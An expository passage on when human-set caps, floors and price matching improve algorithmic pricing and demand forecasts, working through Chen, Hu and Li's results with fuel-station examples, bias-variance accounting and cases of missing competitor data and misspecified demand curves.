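# When human judgement improves an algorithm's decisions despite abundant data

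## The question: why abundant data seems to make human judgement unnecessary

Many firms now leave routine commercial decisions to software. A program uses records of past prices, sales and costs to estimate how customers will respond, then produces a number such as tomorrow's price, next month's demand or the quantity to reorder. Often an employee can still change that number before the firm acts on it. Researchers in operations management, statistics and human-AI interaction have studied when such changes improve the decision and when they make it worse.

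*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) begins with the example of a fuel station whose pricing software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager knows that the station around the corner charges only $4.80, decides that anything above $5.00 is too much, and sets the price at $5.00. If the software had recommended $4.95, the manager would have accepted it. It isn't obvious which price is right. The software uses far more data than the manager, and $5.10 may reflect a rise in demand that the manager has missed. Staying close to the neighbour's price is a crude habit, but it may have worked well for years, and the software may not have the neighbour's price in its data.

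Whether $5.00 is an improvement depends on which price would earn the most profit, and nobody at the station knows that. The most profitable price is the optimal decision, and the loss from any other price is the profit the station gives up by charging it. For a forecast, the usual loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the true figure. Chen and colleagues require only that the loss is never negative and never falls as the decision moves further from the optimum.

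Suppose, for simplicity, that the station's loss also grows with the square of the pricing error. If the optimal price is $4.95, the cap cuts the error from 15 cents to 5. If the optimal price is $5.10, the cap creates a 10-cent error where there was none. The break-even point is $5.05, halfway between the cap and the software's price. A cap can therefore be too low and still help. If the optimal price is $5.03, for example, the manager's price is off by 3 cents and the software's by 7.

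### Ways for a person to intervene

The manager's $5.00 is a guardrail, a limit on what the algorithm may decide. Clipping means replacing a decision outside the guardrail with the nearest permitted value. If A is the algorithmic decision and H the upper limit, the station charges the smaller of A and H. A guardrail can have a lower limit as well as an upper one. In Rotman Insights Hub's *'Don't fire the humans.' Why people are still needed through AI's boom*, an article based on an interview with Chen, a manager believes the price should rise by between 3 and 7 per cent. If the software proposes 10 per cent, the price rises by 7 per cent, but the manager doesn't change a proposal within the range.

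An adjustment has no such limit. A demand planner who knows that a promotion starts on Monday might add 200 units to the forecast, or 2,000. This is ordinary practice in supply chains. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes software producing a first forecast that planners then review and revise, though the paper gives the revising to an AI agent. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, adjustments can raise accuracy when they add important information. They are likely to reduce accuracy when the computer's forecast already contains that information, because the planner then counts the promotion twice. The term "override" covers guardrails, adjustments and replacing the number entirely.

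Handing whole cases to a person is a different arrangement, which computer scientists call "learning to defer". The system either makes the prediction itself or delegates the decision to a human expert (*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, 2026). Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) point out in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that only one of the two then produces the final judgement. At the fuel station there are two judgements about the same gallon of fuel, and somebody has to reconcile them.

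Human knowledge can also be an input to the algorithm instead of an adjustment to its output. The manager could type the neighbour's price into the software every morning, if the software had a place for it. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, tested an algorithm that learns how much weight to put on the planner's judgement and how much on its own predictions. It forecast more accurately than either letting planners adjust the output or simply merging the two forecasts. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) offers a way to check whether an expert has anything to add. The method groups together cases that no model in a given class can tell apart, then tests whether the expert's predictions still correlate with the outcomes inside each group. If they do, the expert can contribute information that those models lack. So even when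 managers' overrides do harm, the managers may still have useful knowledge that the firm is collecting badly.

### What a larger sample removes

The case for leaving the software alone rests on what data can do to error, and for squared error there is an exact accounting. Let θ be the optimal decision in the case at hand. Let m be the best decision anyone could make from the inputs the algorithm receives, and let Ā be the algorithm's average decision over all the samples of a given size that chance might have delivered. Then

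E[(A − θ)²] = E[(Ā − m)²] + E[(A − Ā)²] + E[(m − θ)²].

The terms on the right are squared bias, variance, and the loss due to missing information. The cross terms vanish if the past sample is independent of the present case, given the algorithm's inputs. Bias is systematic error, and variance comes from which days happened to be in the sample. The last term would remain even if the algorithm used its inputs perfectly.

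*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar division for human forecasters and illustrates it with two tosses of a fair coin. The forecaster must give the probability of two heads. With no further information, the best answer is 25 per cent, which gives an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss answers either 0 or 50 per cent, and the average error drops to 0.125. A record of a million earlier rounds would confirm the 25 per cent but leave the error at 0.1875, because it would not include this round's first toss. The remaining 0.125 comes from the second toss, which nobody has seen, so a person may also lack some of the information missing from the data.

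In the same example, a forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one also answers 0 or 50 per cent, and just as confidently. The error then rises to 0.25, which is higher than the error of a forecaster who knows nothing.

Suppose the fuel station's software forecasts daily demand, in hundreds of litres, by averaging recorded sales over the last n days. True demand averages 100, and recorded sales vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 20. A faulty meter leaves 3 units a day out of the record, so the software's forecasts average 97. Expected demand is 95 on days when the rival station is cheap and 105 on days when it is expensive. The two kinds of day are equally common, and the software cannot distinguish them.

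| Days in the sample | Bias squared | Variance | Missing information | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 100 | 25 | 134 |
| 100 | 9 | 4 | 25 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.04 | 25 | 34.04 |
| No limit | 9 | 0 | 25 | 34 |

Increasing the data from 4 days to 100 removes most of the error. Increasing it from 100 days to 10,000, which would take about 27 years, removes less than 4 more units. Someone who glanced at the rival's sign and corrected the forecast by the right amount would remove 25 units.

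"Abundant data" therefore means only that there are so many observations that the variance is negligible. The bias may be as large as ever, and just as much information may be missing. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week on vaccination in the United States. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found it no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people would have been. The respondents did not represent the country, so collecting more responses narrowed the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

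### The argument for leaving the algorithm alone

In a cleaner world the case against overriding is strong. It has two premises:

1. The algorithm's expected loss falls to zero as data accumulate.
2. The person's bound does not improve with data, and it is sometimes wrong.

The conclusion is that beyond some sample size the bound does more harm than good.

Standard statistics supports the first premise when the algorithm is estimating the right quantity. If observations scatter around the optimal decision with variance σ², their average has an expected squared error of σ²/n, and the error of ordinary linear regression typically shrinks at the same rate. Chen and colleagues support the second premise by noting that the human brain is poor at finding complex patterns in large data sets. A hundredfold increase in data would cut the average's typical error to a tenth, but it would not make a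 manager's sense of what counts as too expensive ten times more accurate.

Suppose, to illustrate the premises, that the station's meter is repaired, the rival's price makes no difference and daily variation follows a bell curve. True expected demand is now 100 every day, and the software's expected squared error after n days of data is 400/n. The manager caps the forecast at 98 on one day in ten, for no good reason, and sets the cap too high to matter on the others. With 25 days of data, this lowers the average loss from 16 to about 15.5, because a small sample often produces forecasts such as 106, which are further from the truth than 98. With 100 days, it raises the loss from 4 to about 4.1, and with 10,000 days from 0.04 to about 0.44. The cap becomes harmful because more data removes the forecast errors it used to correct but not the cap's own error, even though the manager's judgement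 is no worse than before. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

A manager could set a cap high enough that it never excludes the optimal decision. Such a cap does no harm, but as the software's forecasts get closer to 100, it almost never changes the decision.

So the argument is valid, near enough, and anyone who wants to defend overriding in a data-rich firm has to deny a premise.

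The algorithm's loss may not fall to zero. Chen and colleagues give three reasons: the software may ignore a competitor, it may assume the wrong form of relationship between price and demand (misspecification), or some of its data may be wrong (contamination). In each case the loss settles at a positive number, like the 34 in the table. They also mention conditions unlike anything in the training data, where a long record is of little use. These problems are not unusual. Officials of the US aid agency USAID told Hewage, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues (2025, *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting*) that planners at local health sites often change the system's forecasts. The planners may know that a product is about to be discontinued, or that recorded consumption understates demand because a clinic that has run out of a product hands none out.

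The person's bound may also be better than the second premise implies. A manager who reads the rival's sign each morning can update the bound as the facts change. An analyst can also take the bound from the firm's own data, using a simpler method than the algorithm's. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, the analyst looks up which of the prices tried so far earned the most and allows only the range between its two neighbours on the list. As sales at each price accumulate, that range comes to include the optimal price, so the bound improves with data. A person might also be good at judging when not to set a bound, which would make bad bounds rare.

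Denying a premise blocks the conclusion, but it does not show that overriding the software helps. If the software's prices are too high, a cap may correct them but a floor cannot. The size of the correction matters as much as its direction. At the station with the faulty meter and the influential rival, a manager might always know whether the rival is cheap today but move the forecast by 15 units when 5 would be right. Every correction would be in the right direction, yet together they would replace the loss of 25 due to missing information with a loss of 100.

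### Two standards of success

Whether human judgement "helps" depends on the comparison, and studies of people working with algorithms use different ones. One standard is that a person's override beats the algorithm alone. A stricter standard, called complementarity, is that the person and the algorithm together beat either one alone. Campagner and colleagues call this synergy and derive formal conditions for it. Many experiments instead test only whether people do better with an algorithm's assistance than without it, an improvement that *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) calls "human augmentation".

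Whether combining people with AI appears to help can depend on what the combination is compared with. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people working with AI beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the experimenters had also measured the AI by itself, the combination fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied a great deal between experiments, and most of the tasks were very unlike pricing fuel, so these averages don't predict the result at a given firm. But they show how a company that only compares its staff with and without the software could see them improve and miss that the software would have done better alone.

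Chen and colleagues' theorems compare the clipped decision only with the algorithm's raw decision. They could hardly compare it with the manager's own decision, since a guardrail doesn't specify one. A station manager who won't go above $5.00 might charge $4.80 if the software broke down. The theorems therefore do not establish that the combination gives better results "than either could achieve alone", although Rotman Insights Hub reports that the study confirms this.

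A firm that already runs the software and is deciding whether its managers should keep the power to override it needs to know whether the software with overrides does better than the software alone. If the managers could also do the job unaided, the combination should beat their unaided decisions too. Suppose the software's average loss is 40 and clipping reduces it to 35. Clipping helps, but if the manager's own prices would have lost only 30, the firm would do better to switch the software off.

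## When a human limit lowers the algorithm's loss

Chen and colleagues work out exactly how a human cap changes the software's expected loss. Here A is the algorithm's decision, H is the cap and θ is the optimal decision (X_a, X_h and x* in their paper). The firm acts on min(A, H).

A varies with the sample, and H varies because the manager may be stricter on some days than on others. A and H can also be related, for instance if the manager looks at the software's price before deciding what is too high. As required earlier, the loss l(x) never falls as x moves away from θ, which makes it quasiconvex. It doesn't have to be symmetrical. For example, a baker may lose more by baking 20 loaves too few than by baking 20 too many.

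### The exact gain from a cap

When A is at or below H, the cap changes nothing. When A is above H, the firm bears the loss l(H) instead of l(A). On average, then, the cap reduces the loss by

E[l(A)] − E[l(min(A, H))] = E[(l(A) − l(H)) · 1(H ≤ A)],

where 1(H ≤ A) equals 1 if H is at or below A and 0 otherwise. A positive result means that the cap helps. The manager's skill at pricing fuel without the software doesn't enter the formula, and neither do the days when the software stays under the cap. All that counts is how the cap compares with the software's number when the software goes over it.

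On those days, the effect depends on where θ lies.

| Order of the numbers | What the cap does |
|---|---|
| θ ≤ H < A | Brings the decision closer to θ, so the loss cannot rise |
| H < A ≤ θ | Takes the decision further from θ, so the loss cannot fall |
| H < θ < A | Turns a decision that was too high into one that is too low; the loss falls only if l(H) is less than l(A) |

The fuel station's software sets a price of $5.10, but the station caps it at $5.00. This example belongs in the top row if the best price is $4.95 and in the bottom row if it is $5.03.

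### Limits that always admit the optimal decision

If H is never below θ, only the top row can occur. The cap then cannot increase the loss on any day, however good the software is and however the manager chose the number. The same is true of a range that always includes θ.

This guarantee holds only if the loss is quasiconvex, meaning that it has a single low point. A perfume might earn most at $40, earn nearly as much at $90 because some buyers take a high price as a sign of quality, and hardly sell at $65. A cap of $65 allows the best price, but it lowers a recommendation of $90 to $65, the worst of the three prices. A firm should therefore check that its loss is quasiconvex before treating a generous cap as harmless.

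Statisticians had studied the squared-error version of this problem for decades. Marchand and Strawderman (2004), in *Estimation in restricted parameter spaces*, review methods for estimating a quantity when the range of possible values is restricted. The basic result is geometrical and covers several decisions at once. Treat the software's decisions as a single point A, the optimal decisions as a point θ, and let K be the set of points that the limits permit. K is convex if the straight line between any two permitted points contains only permitted points. Clipping replaces A with P, the nearest point in K. If K is convex and contains θ, then

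|A − θ|² ≥ |A − P|² + |P − θ|².

The lines from P to A and from P to θ meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step from P towards θ would stay inside K and end up closer to A, so P would not be the nearest point. Clipping therefore lowers the squared error by at least the square of the distance it moves the decision, for every estimate as well as on average.

Retailers use limits that tie several prices together. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes the clearance rules at the fashion chain Zara, where basic tops that cost €19.95 during the season may never become cheaper than those that cost €14.95. Suppose software proposed €9 for the more expensive tops and €11 for the cheaper ones. The nearest permitted pair of prices is €10 for both. If the best prices were €12 and €9, moving to the permitted pair would reduce the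 total squared error from 13 to 5. The guarantee would not hold if the best prices themselves broke the rule, for example because the more expensive tops had gone badly out of fashion.

*Methods for improving estimators of truncated circular parameters* (2016) finds that moving an estimate to the nearest permitted value can fail to improve it when the values are directions on a circle. For example, suppose a delivery must arrive between midnight and noon, and the best time is midnight. If software proposes 5 p.m., the nearest permitted time on a 24-hour clock is noon, and the error grows from seven hours to twelve. Prices and quantities lie on a straight line, so they avoid this problem.

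A tighter limit that still admits θ is always at least as good as a looser one when there is a single decision, but it may not be when there are two. *Risk reversal for least squares estimators under nested convex constraints* (Al-Ghattas, 2026) compares two limits that both admit θ. In one version of the example, θ is (0, 0), the loose limit is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1), and the tight limit is the edge from (0, 0) to (2, 1). When the noise is very large, almost every clipped estimate ends up at a corner. With the edge, about half of them land on (2, 1), where the squared error is 5, so the average error is 2.5. With the triangle, some of these land on (0, 1) instead, where the squared error is only 1, and the average falls to about 2.38.

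Both limits still give a lower loss than the unclipped estimate. In this example, the tight limit is the better of the two when there is little noise. Averaging n observations divides the noise by √n, so the reversal mostly matters for firms with poor data.

### Limits that are sometimes wrong

A manager who doesn't know θ cannot promise that the cap will admit it. To apply the exact formula, the firm would need l(A) and l(H) for the same occasion, and it usually sees only the loss from the number it used. Chen and colleagues therefore derive two simpler tests. The cap is certain to help if

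E[l(A) · 1(A > θ, H ≤ θ)] ≥ E[l(H) · 1(H ≤ θ)].

This condition is sufficient for the cap to lower the algorithm's loss, because it overstates the cap's harm and understates its benefit. The right-hand side counts as harm every occasion on which the cap is too low, even when the software's number is lower still and the cap has no effect. The left-hand side counts as benefit only the software's overshoots on those same occasions, and leaves out any benefit from caps that were high enough.

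The cap can help only if

E[l(A) · 1(A ≥ θ)] ≥ E[l(H) · 1(H ≤ θ, A > θ)].

This condition is necessary, and a cap that fails it does harm, because the calculation already overstates the cap's benefit. It assumes that the cap removes all the loss from overshooting, and it omits the harm done when the software's figure is already too low and the cap pushes the decision lower.

Both become easier to use when A and H are independent, meaning that the software's error has no bearing on the manager's cap. Let U be the software's expected loss from overshooting, E[l(A) · 1(A > θ)]. Let q be the probability that the cap is too low and h the average loss l(H) when it is. Then, apart from exact ties,

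- the cap is certain to help if U ≥ h;
- the cap can help only if U ≥ q · h · P(A > θ).

A firm can estimate these quantities from separate records of the software's decisions and the manager's caps. This is practical for forecasts, because the firm eventually learns the true figure, but harder for prices, because no one observes the best price.

Surprisingly, the sufficient condition doesn't include q. Even a cap that is almost never too low can do harm. The cap does no harm on days when it is high enough, so its overall effect depends on how far too low it is on the other days. Chen and colleagues construct an example with squared-error loss in which the cap applies on only a small fraction of occasions. On those occasions it is at least 1 unit too low, with an average squared shortfall of 3. If the variance of the software's decision is below 1.5, the cap raises the expected loss however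 small that fraction is, though the increase is smaller when the fraction is smaller.

### How many days of data before the cap does harm

The fuel station with the repaired meter shows how much the two tests can differ. The software's forecast is the average of n days of sales. Daily sales have a standard deviation of 20, so the forecast has variance 400/n around θ. Suppose the manager's cap is 2 units too low on one day in four and never binds on the others, and which days these are is independent of the forecast.

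Half of the software's expected squared error comes from forecasts that are too high, so U = 200/n. A cap 2 units too low has a squared error of h = 4. The probabilities are q = 1/4 and P(A > θ) = 1/2.

- The sufficient condition is 200/n ≥ 4, which holds up to n = 50.
- The necessary condition is 200/n ≥ 1/4 × 4 × 1/2 = 1/2, which fails once n exceeds 400.

Between 50 and 400 days these tests leave the matter open, but in this example the exact formula can settle it. Let s = 20/√n be the standard error of the forecast, which is its typical distance from θ, and let k = 2/s = √n/10 be the cap's shortfall measured in standard errors. On a day when the cap is too low, it binds whenever the forecast is above θ − 2, and the expected gain is

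s²[Φ(k) − kφ(k)] − 4Φ(k) = s²[(1 − k²)Φ(k) − kφ(k)].

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at k, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of k. The first term on the left-hand side is the squared error that the cap removes, and the second is the squared error that it introduces. The two are equal when k is about 0.84. Since n = 100k², the break-even point is about 70.5 days, so the cap helps slightly with 70 days of data and does harm with 71.

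| Days of data | Expected squared error, software alone | Expected squared error with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16.00 | 14.63 |
| 50 | 8.00 | 7.68 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 4.24 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1.03 |

The break-even point would be the same if the manager set the bad cap on one day in ten, or every day, because the frequency changes only the size of the gain or loss. For an average with bell-shaped errors, a cap that is too low still helps if its shortfall is less than about 0.84 standard errors.

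This agrees with Escobar and Skarpness (1987), who showed in *Mean square error and efficiency of the least squares estimator* that keeping a regression estimate within an interval lowers its mean squared error if the errors are normally distributed and the constraint is "satisfied or nearly satisfied". In the station's example, "nearly" means within 0.84 standard errors.

A manager who doubts the cap could also apply it less rigidly. *Inference for a constrained parameter in presence of an uncertain constraint* (Marchand and Nicoleris, 2018) treats the limit as uncertain. Its method is for a lower limit, but it can also soften a cap. The revised forecast is A − c · s · R(c(H − A)/s), where R = φ/Φ and c runs from 0, which ignores the cap, to 1, which treats it as certain. Setting c to 1/2 means believing that the true limit lies around the stated one with a standard deviation of about 1.7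 standard errors of the forecast.

With 100 days of data and a cap of 98, this rule changes a forecast of 102 to about 100.5, where clipping would give 98. It also lowers a forecast of 94 slightly, to 93.7. The rule improves on the raw estimate as long as the stated limit is wrong by less than about 0.94 standard errors, compared with 0.84 for clipping. At the station, this extra tolerance would move the break-even point only from 70 days to about 88. But when the limit is right, the rule generally gains less than one that trusts the limit fully.

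Which forecasts the manager caps can matter much more. Take 100 days of data, with θ at 100 and the cap at 98. Applying the cap to every forecast raises the expected squared error from 4 to 4.97. Applying it only to forecasts above 103 lowers the error to 3.22, because an error of 2 then always replaces an error of more than 3. The cap then depends on the software's forecast, so the simplified conditions for independent caps no longer apply.

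### Tight and loose caps

Suppose the manager applies the same cap every day. With θ at 100 and 100 days of data, the software alone has an expected squared error of 4.

| Fixed cap | Expected squared error with the cap |
|---|---|
| 96 | 16.16 |
| 98 | 4.97 |
| 99 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 2.00 |
| 101 | 2.37 |
| 102 | 3.03 |
| 104 | 3.84 |

Chen and colleagues prove that the best cap is θ for any loss that meets their assumption. A small increase in a fixed cap changes the decision only on days when the software's choice is above the cap, and it raises the decision by the same small amount on each of those days. This is an improvement while the cap is below θ and a mistake once the cap is above it.

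This is useless as advice, because a manager who knew θ would set the decision to θ and not need the software. The table is more helpful for showing the effect of mistakes. A cap that is 4 units too high gives up nearly all of the possible gain but does no damage, while one that is 4 units too low quadruples the loss.

Chen and colleagues also remark, correctly, that the best fixed cap needs no buffer above θ, but a manager who has to guess θ usually does need one. Suppose θ is 100 and the guess is equally likely to be 4 units too high or too low. Capping at the guess gives a cap of 96 or 104 and an average loss of 10. Adding 4 to every guess gives a cap of 100 or 108 and an average loss of 3. The cap of 108 has almost no practical effect, but the buffer prevents the manager from ever using a cap of 96.

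### Floors, ranges and changing conditions

For a floor, the same results hold with the directions reversed. The firm acts on the larger of A and the floor L, and the gain is the average of l(A) − l(L) over the occasions when A is below L. Chen and colleagues give the example of a fuel station that keeps its markup between $0.10 and $0.30 a litre whatever the software recommends. A price cannot be above the cap and below the floor at once, so the gain from a range is the gain from the cap plus the gain from the floor.

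One good limit can therefore make up for a bad one. With 100 days of data, the earlier cap that is 2 units too low on one day in four raises the expected loss from 4 to 4.24. θ is 100, and if the manager also refuses any forecast below 97, this floor lowers the expected loss by 0.44, to 3.80. Chen and colleagues' sufficient condition for a range compares the combined benefit of the cap and floor with their combined harm, so the two limits don't each have to pass separately.

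In practice, θ changes with conditions. A fuel station's best price depends on the cost of crude oil, for example, and good software takes that cost as an input. The exact formula still applies, with the average now taken over conditions as well as samples, but a manager's fixed limit may fit some conditions and not others. Suppose the station's software now receives the rival's price and forecasts demand almost perfectly. Demand is 95 on days when the rival's price is low and 105 on days when it is high. A constant cap of 100 on the forecast has no effect on the low-price days and creates a squared error of 25 on the high-price days. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the cap raises the average loss from nearly zero to about 12.5, even though it equals average demand.

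### What happens as the data accumulate

As the software's decision approaches θ, the clipped decision approaches min(θ, H). In ordinary cases like the station's, the clipped decision's expected loss approaches q · h, the probability that the cap is too low times the average loss when it is. For the station this limit is 1/4 × 4 = 1, which is why the capped error in the first table is still 1.03 after 10,000 days. The software's own loss keeps falling towards zero, so it eventually does better without the cap.

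The necessary condition leads to the same conclusion. When the software's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the condition requires either that the expected loss from caps that are too low shrink at least as fast, or that the limits almost always contain θ. Chen and colleagues consider both unrealistic for human knowledge.

The station's figures suggest that they are right. With 10,000 days of data the standard error is 0.2, so a cap set more than about 0.17 units too low would do harm. Even a perfect cap, fixed at θ, would lower the expected squared error only from 0.04 to 0.02, whereas a manager who set the cap 2 units too low could raise the squared error by up to 4 units.

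None of this follows if the software's data or model has a lasting flaw, because its loss then never falls to zero.

### Rare errors of enormous size

The expected loss can also stay high when the software is almost always right. Statisticians call an estimate consistent if the probability that it misses the truth by more than any given amount falls to zero as the sample grows. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee that the expected loss will fall, so it doesn't establish the first premise of the argument against overriding, which concerns the expected loss.

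Software that uses n observations might be exactly right with probability 1 − 1/n and too high by n with probability 1/n. It is wrong once in 100 times with 100 observations and once in 10,000 times with 10,000, so it is consistent. But its expected squared error is n² × 1/n = n, which grows without limit as the number of observations increases.

A very loose cap is enough to fix this. Suppose the manager rejects anything more than 10 units above θ. The expected squared error becomes 100/n once n passes 10. With 10,000 observations, the cap cuts the error from 10,000 to 0.01. The cap never excludes the right answer, so it adds no error on ordinary days. Even an unreliable cap greatly reduces the error. If the cap is 2 units below θ a quarter of the time and 10 units above it otherwise, the expected squared error is 1 + 75/n, or about 1.01 with 10,000 observations.

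The example is artificial, but a standard pricing formula has a similar weakness. If demand is α − βp at price p, revenue is highest at p = α/(2β), and simple pricing software puts its estimates of α and β into that formula. Suppose demand is 100 − 10p, so the best price is $5, and the prices tried so far also average $5. If chance variation in sales makes the estimate of β 0.1 instead of 10, the formula returns a price of about $250. An estimate just below zero produces a huge negative price. When the noise in demand follows a bell curve, such samples become extremely rare as data accumulate but never impossible, and the expected squared error of the price is infinite at every sample size. If a rule keeps the price between $2 and $10, the expected squared error is finite and shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

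How much this matters depends on what the firm loses. At $250, nobody buys fuel and the station loses a day's revenue. That is the most it can lose by pricing too high, so its expected loss in money does fall to zero as the bad samples become rarer. An order for a million litres could cost it more than a day's revenue, because the supplier may deliver the fuel.

Real pricing programs have produced numbers of this kind. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology text, for more than a million dollars. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) worked out the pattern by watching the listings. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

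Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have had to buy a copy if anyone ordered one, so it needed a margin. Together, the rules multiplied both prices by about 1.268 a day, doubling them roughly every three days. At that rate, a price of $135 takes about 51 days to reach $23,698,655.93, where bordeebook's price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97.

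Eisen noted that neither program had a "sanity check" on its prices. A $1,000 cap at either shop would have stopped the spiral at both, since each price depended on the other, even though the cap would have been far too loose to help anyone price the book well. If only profnath had capped its price at $1,000, bordeebook's would have stopped at about $1,271.

Unlike the consistent software, the two textbook sellers' programs were not estimating anything, so more data could not have made their error rarer. In both cases, though, the error was so far outside the normal range that a person with only a rough idea of the right answer could have caught it.

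The spiral probably cost the booksellers little, since a buyer could still get a used copy for $35.54 and the booksellers could lose at most a sale. Setting prices too low can be much more expensive, because customers buy at those prices. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention another failure of automatic pricing, in which thousands of products went on sale at £0.01 and many small vendors lost up to £100,000. Preventing those losses would have required a minimum price equal to the cost of the goods rather than a cap.

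## Errors that more data does not remove

Most lasting errors are of ordinary size, unlike the $23 million book price that even a very loose cap would have stopped. Software with no record of a rival may charge 39 every day when 33 would earn more, and neither price looks absurd. Any of the three flaws that Chen and colleagues analyse can make software settle on a wrong price like this: a missing competitor, the wrong demand curve or wrong data.

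If the loss is symmetrical and the software's decision settles 5 units too high, a person can cap it at almost 5 units too low and still reduce the loss. Because the software's error persists, this margin doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

### A competitor missing from the data

Suppose demand at the fuel station is α − βp + γp′, where p is the station's price and p′ is the rival's. Both β and γ are positive, and β is larger because customers respond more strongly to the station's own price. The software has no record of p′, so it fits α − βp by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared error. It then recommends the price that would earn the most revenue on that line. Chen and colleagues use revenue instead of profit because they leave out the cost of the fuel.

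The error arises because the two stations' prices tend to move together. When crude oil becomes more expensive, both stations raise their prices, and each loses fewer customers than it would have lost by raising its price alone. The station's records therefore make its customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Let ρ be the correlation between the two prices, and suppose that both have the same variance and the same mean μ. With unlimited data, the fitted slope is β − γρ instead of β, and Chen and colleagues show that the recommended price approaches

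(α + γμ(1 − ρ)) / (2(β − γρ)).

If α = 100, β = 2 and γ = 1, the equilibrium price, at which neither station would gain by changing its price alone, is 33.3. If the two stations' past prices averaged 33.3 and had a correlation of 0.5, the software settles on 38.9. It would settle on 33.3 with no correlation and on 50 with perfect correlation, which is the price the stations would choose if they colluded.

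The proposed safeguard is price matching, in which the manager looks at the rival's sign and charges the rival's price or the software's, whichever is lower. Chen and colleagues prove that this raises revenue if the rival's price lies between a threshold and the software's price, provided that past prices averaged at least the equilibrium price. In the example, the threshold is 22.2. When the rival charges that price, the station's best reply is about 30.6. Matching the rival at 22.2 and charging the software's price of 38.9 then earn the same revenue, because revenue is quadratic in the station's own price and both prices are about 8.3 from the best reply.

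| Rival's price | Revenue at the software's 38.9 | Revenue from matching | Revenue from the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,642 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| 22.2 | 1,728 | 1,728 | 1,867 |
| 30 | 2,031 | 2,100 | 2,113 |
| 33.3 | 2,160 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| 36 | 2,264 | 2,304 | 2,312 |

Matching the rival's price cuts too far whenever the rival charges less than 33.3. If the rival charges 30, for example, the best reply is 32.5. Matching still captures most of the possible gain in that case, because 30 is much closer to 32.5 than 38.9 is.

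The theorem takes the rival's price as given, but a rival that notices the matching may change its price. A rival charging 30 earns about 2,367 while the station charges 38.9, but only 2,100 once the station matches. If the rival expected this, its best price would be 38.9, where each station earns about 2,376. The matching rule would therefore help keep prices high, which would benefit both stations at their customers' expense. If the rival's software instead always charged slightly less than the station, each cut would trigger another and prices would fall. Once the rival's price fell below 22.2, the station would do better to stop matching it.

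The rival may also use software with the same gap in its data. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) models firms that each fit a straight-line demand curve to their own prices and sales, charge the price with the highest predicted profit, and refit the curve as new sales come in. Each firm treats the effect of its rivals' prices as noise. Prices end up above the competitive level even though the firms never coordinate. Matching the rival's price does little in such a market, because that price is also too high. The stations may not want a correction, since each earns more when both charge 38.9 than when both charge 33.3.

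Giving the software the rival's price could fix this error, because with enough data it could then estimate all three parameters and charge the best reply. In his interview with Rotman Insights Hub, Chen says that this is possible but often impractical, since staff would have to collect and enter the prices and somebody would have to program the software to weight them correctly. He prefers a simple rule, which is to charge the lower of the software's price and the market average. Fuel retailers, though, can buy software that uses rivals' prices. The vendor of PDI Fuel Pricing, the product in Chen and colleagues' opening example, advertises "live competitive insights", although a station may have to subscribe to a service to get its local rivals' prices.

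The station can also correct the error without data on the rival by choosing its own price at random on some days. Its prices on those days are uncorrelated with the rival's, and a line fitted to data from those days leads to a price of 33.3. Against a rival at 30, this earns 2,111, slightly more than matching. Against a rival at 20, it earns 1,778, compared with 1,600 from matching. This works only if the software learns from the random days alone. The firms in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* also begin with independently chosen prices, but they then add every later price to the same record.

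The station needs to know how its sales change when only its own price changes, but in the past the rival's price usually changed too. A more flexible demand curve would not solve this problem, because the straight line can already describe the past relationship between the station's price and its sales well.

### The wrong demand curve

Now suppose there is no competitor, but the software assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, when it really follows a curve. A shop has tested evenly spaced prices from its unit cost up to its normal price and has recorded sales many times at each. Retailers usually run such tests as promotions because they worry about how customers would react to anything else, so they may test only a few prices for a long time.

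Suppose true demand at price p is 100·exp(−p), so that each increase of 1 in the price reduces demand by about 63 per cent. The unit cost is 1, and the tested prices are the whole numbers from 1 to 11. Profit is highest at a price of 2, where it is about 13.5. With enough observations, the fitted line is roughly 19.3 − 2.34p, and the software recommends a price of 4.63. The line predicts sales of about 8.5 at that price, but actual sales are about 1 and profit is about 3.5.

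The recommended price is so high because hardly anyone buys at the upper test prices, and those points near zero flatten the fitted line. For a straight demand line, the best price is halfway between the unit cost and the price at which predicted demand reaches zero, which is about 8.3 here. If the shop tests evenly spaced prices and demand never rises with price, least squares puts that zero point at least two-thirds of the way from the unit cost to the highest price tested. The recommended price is therefore at least a third of the way along that range, however steeply demand really falls, so testing very high prices pushes the software towards a high price even if nobody buys at them.

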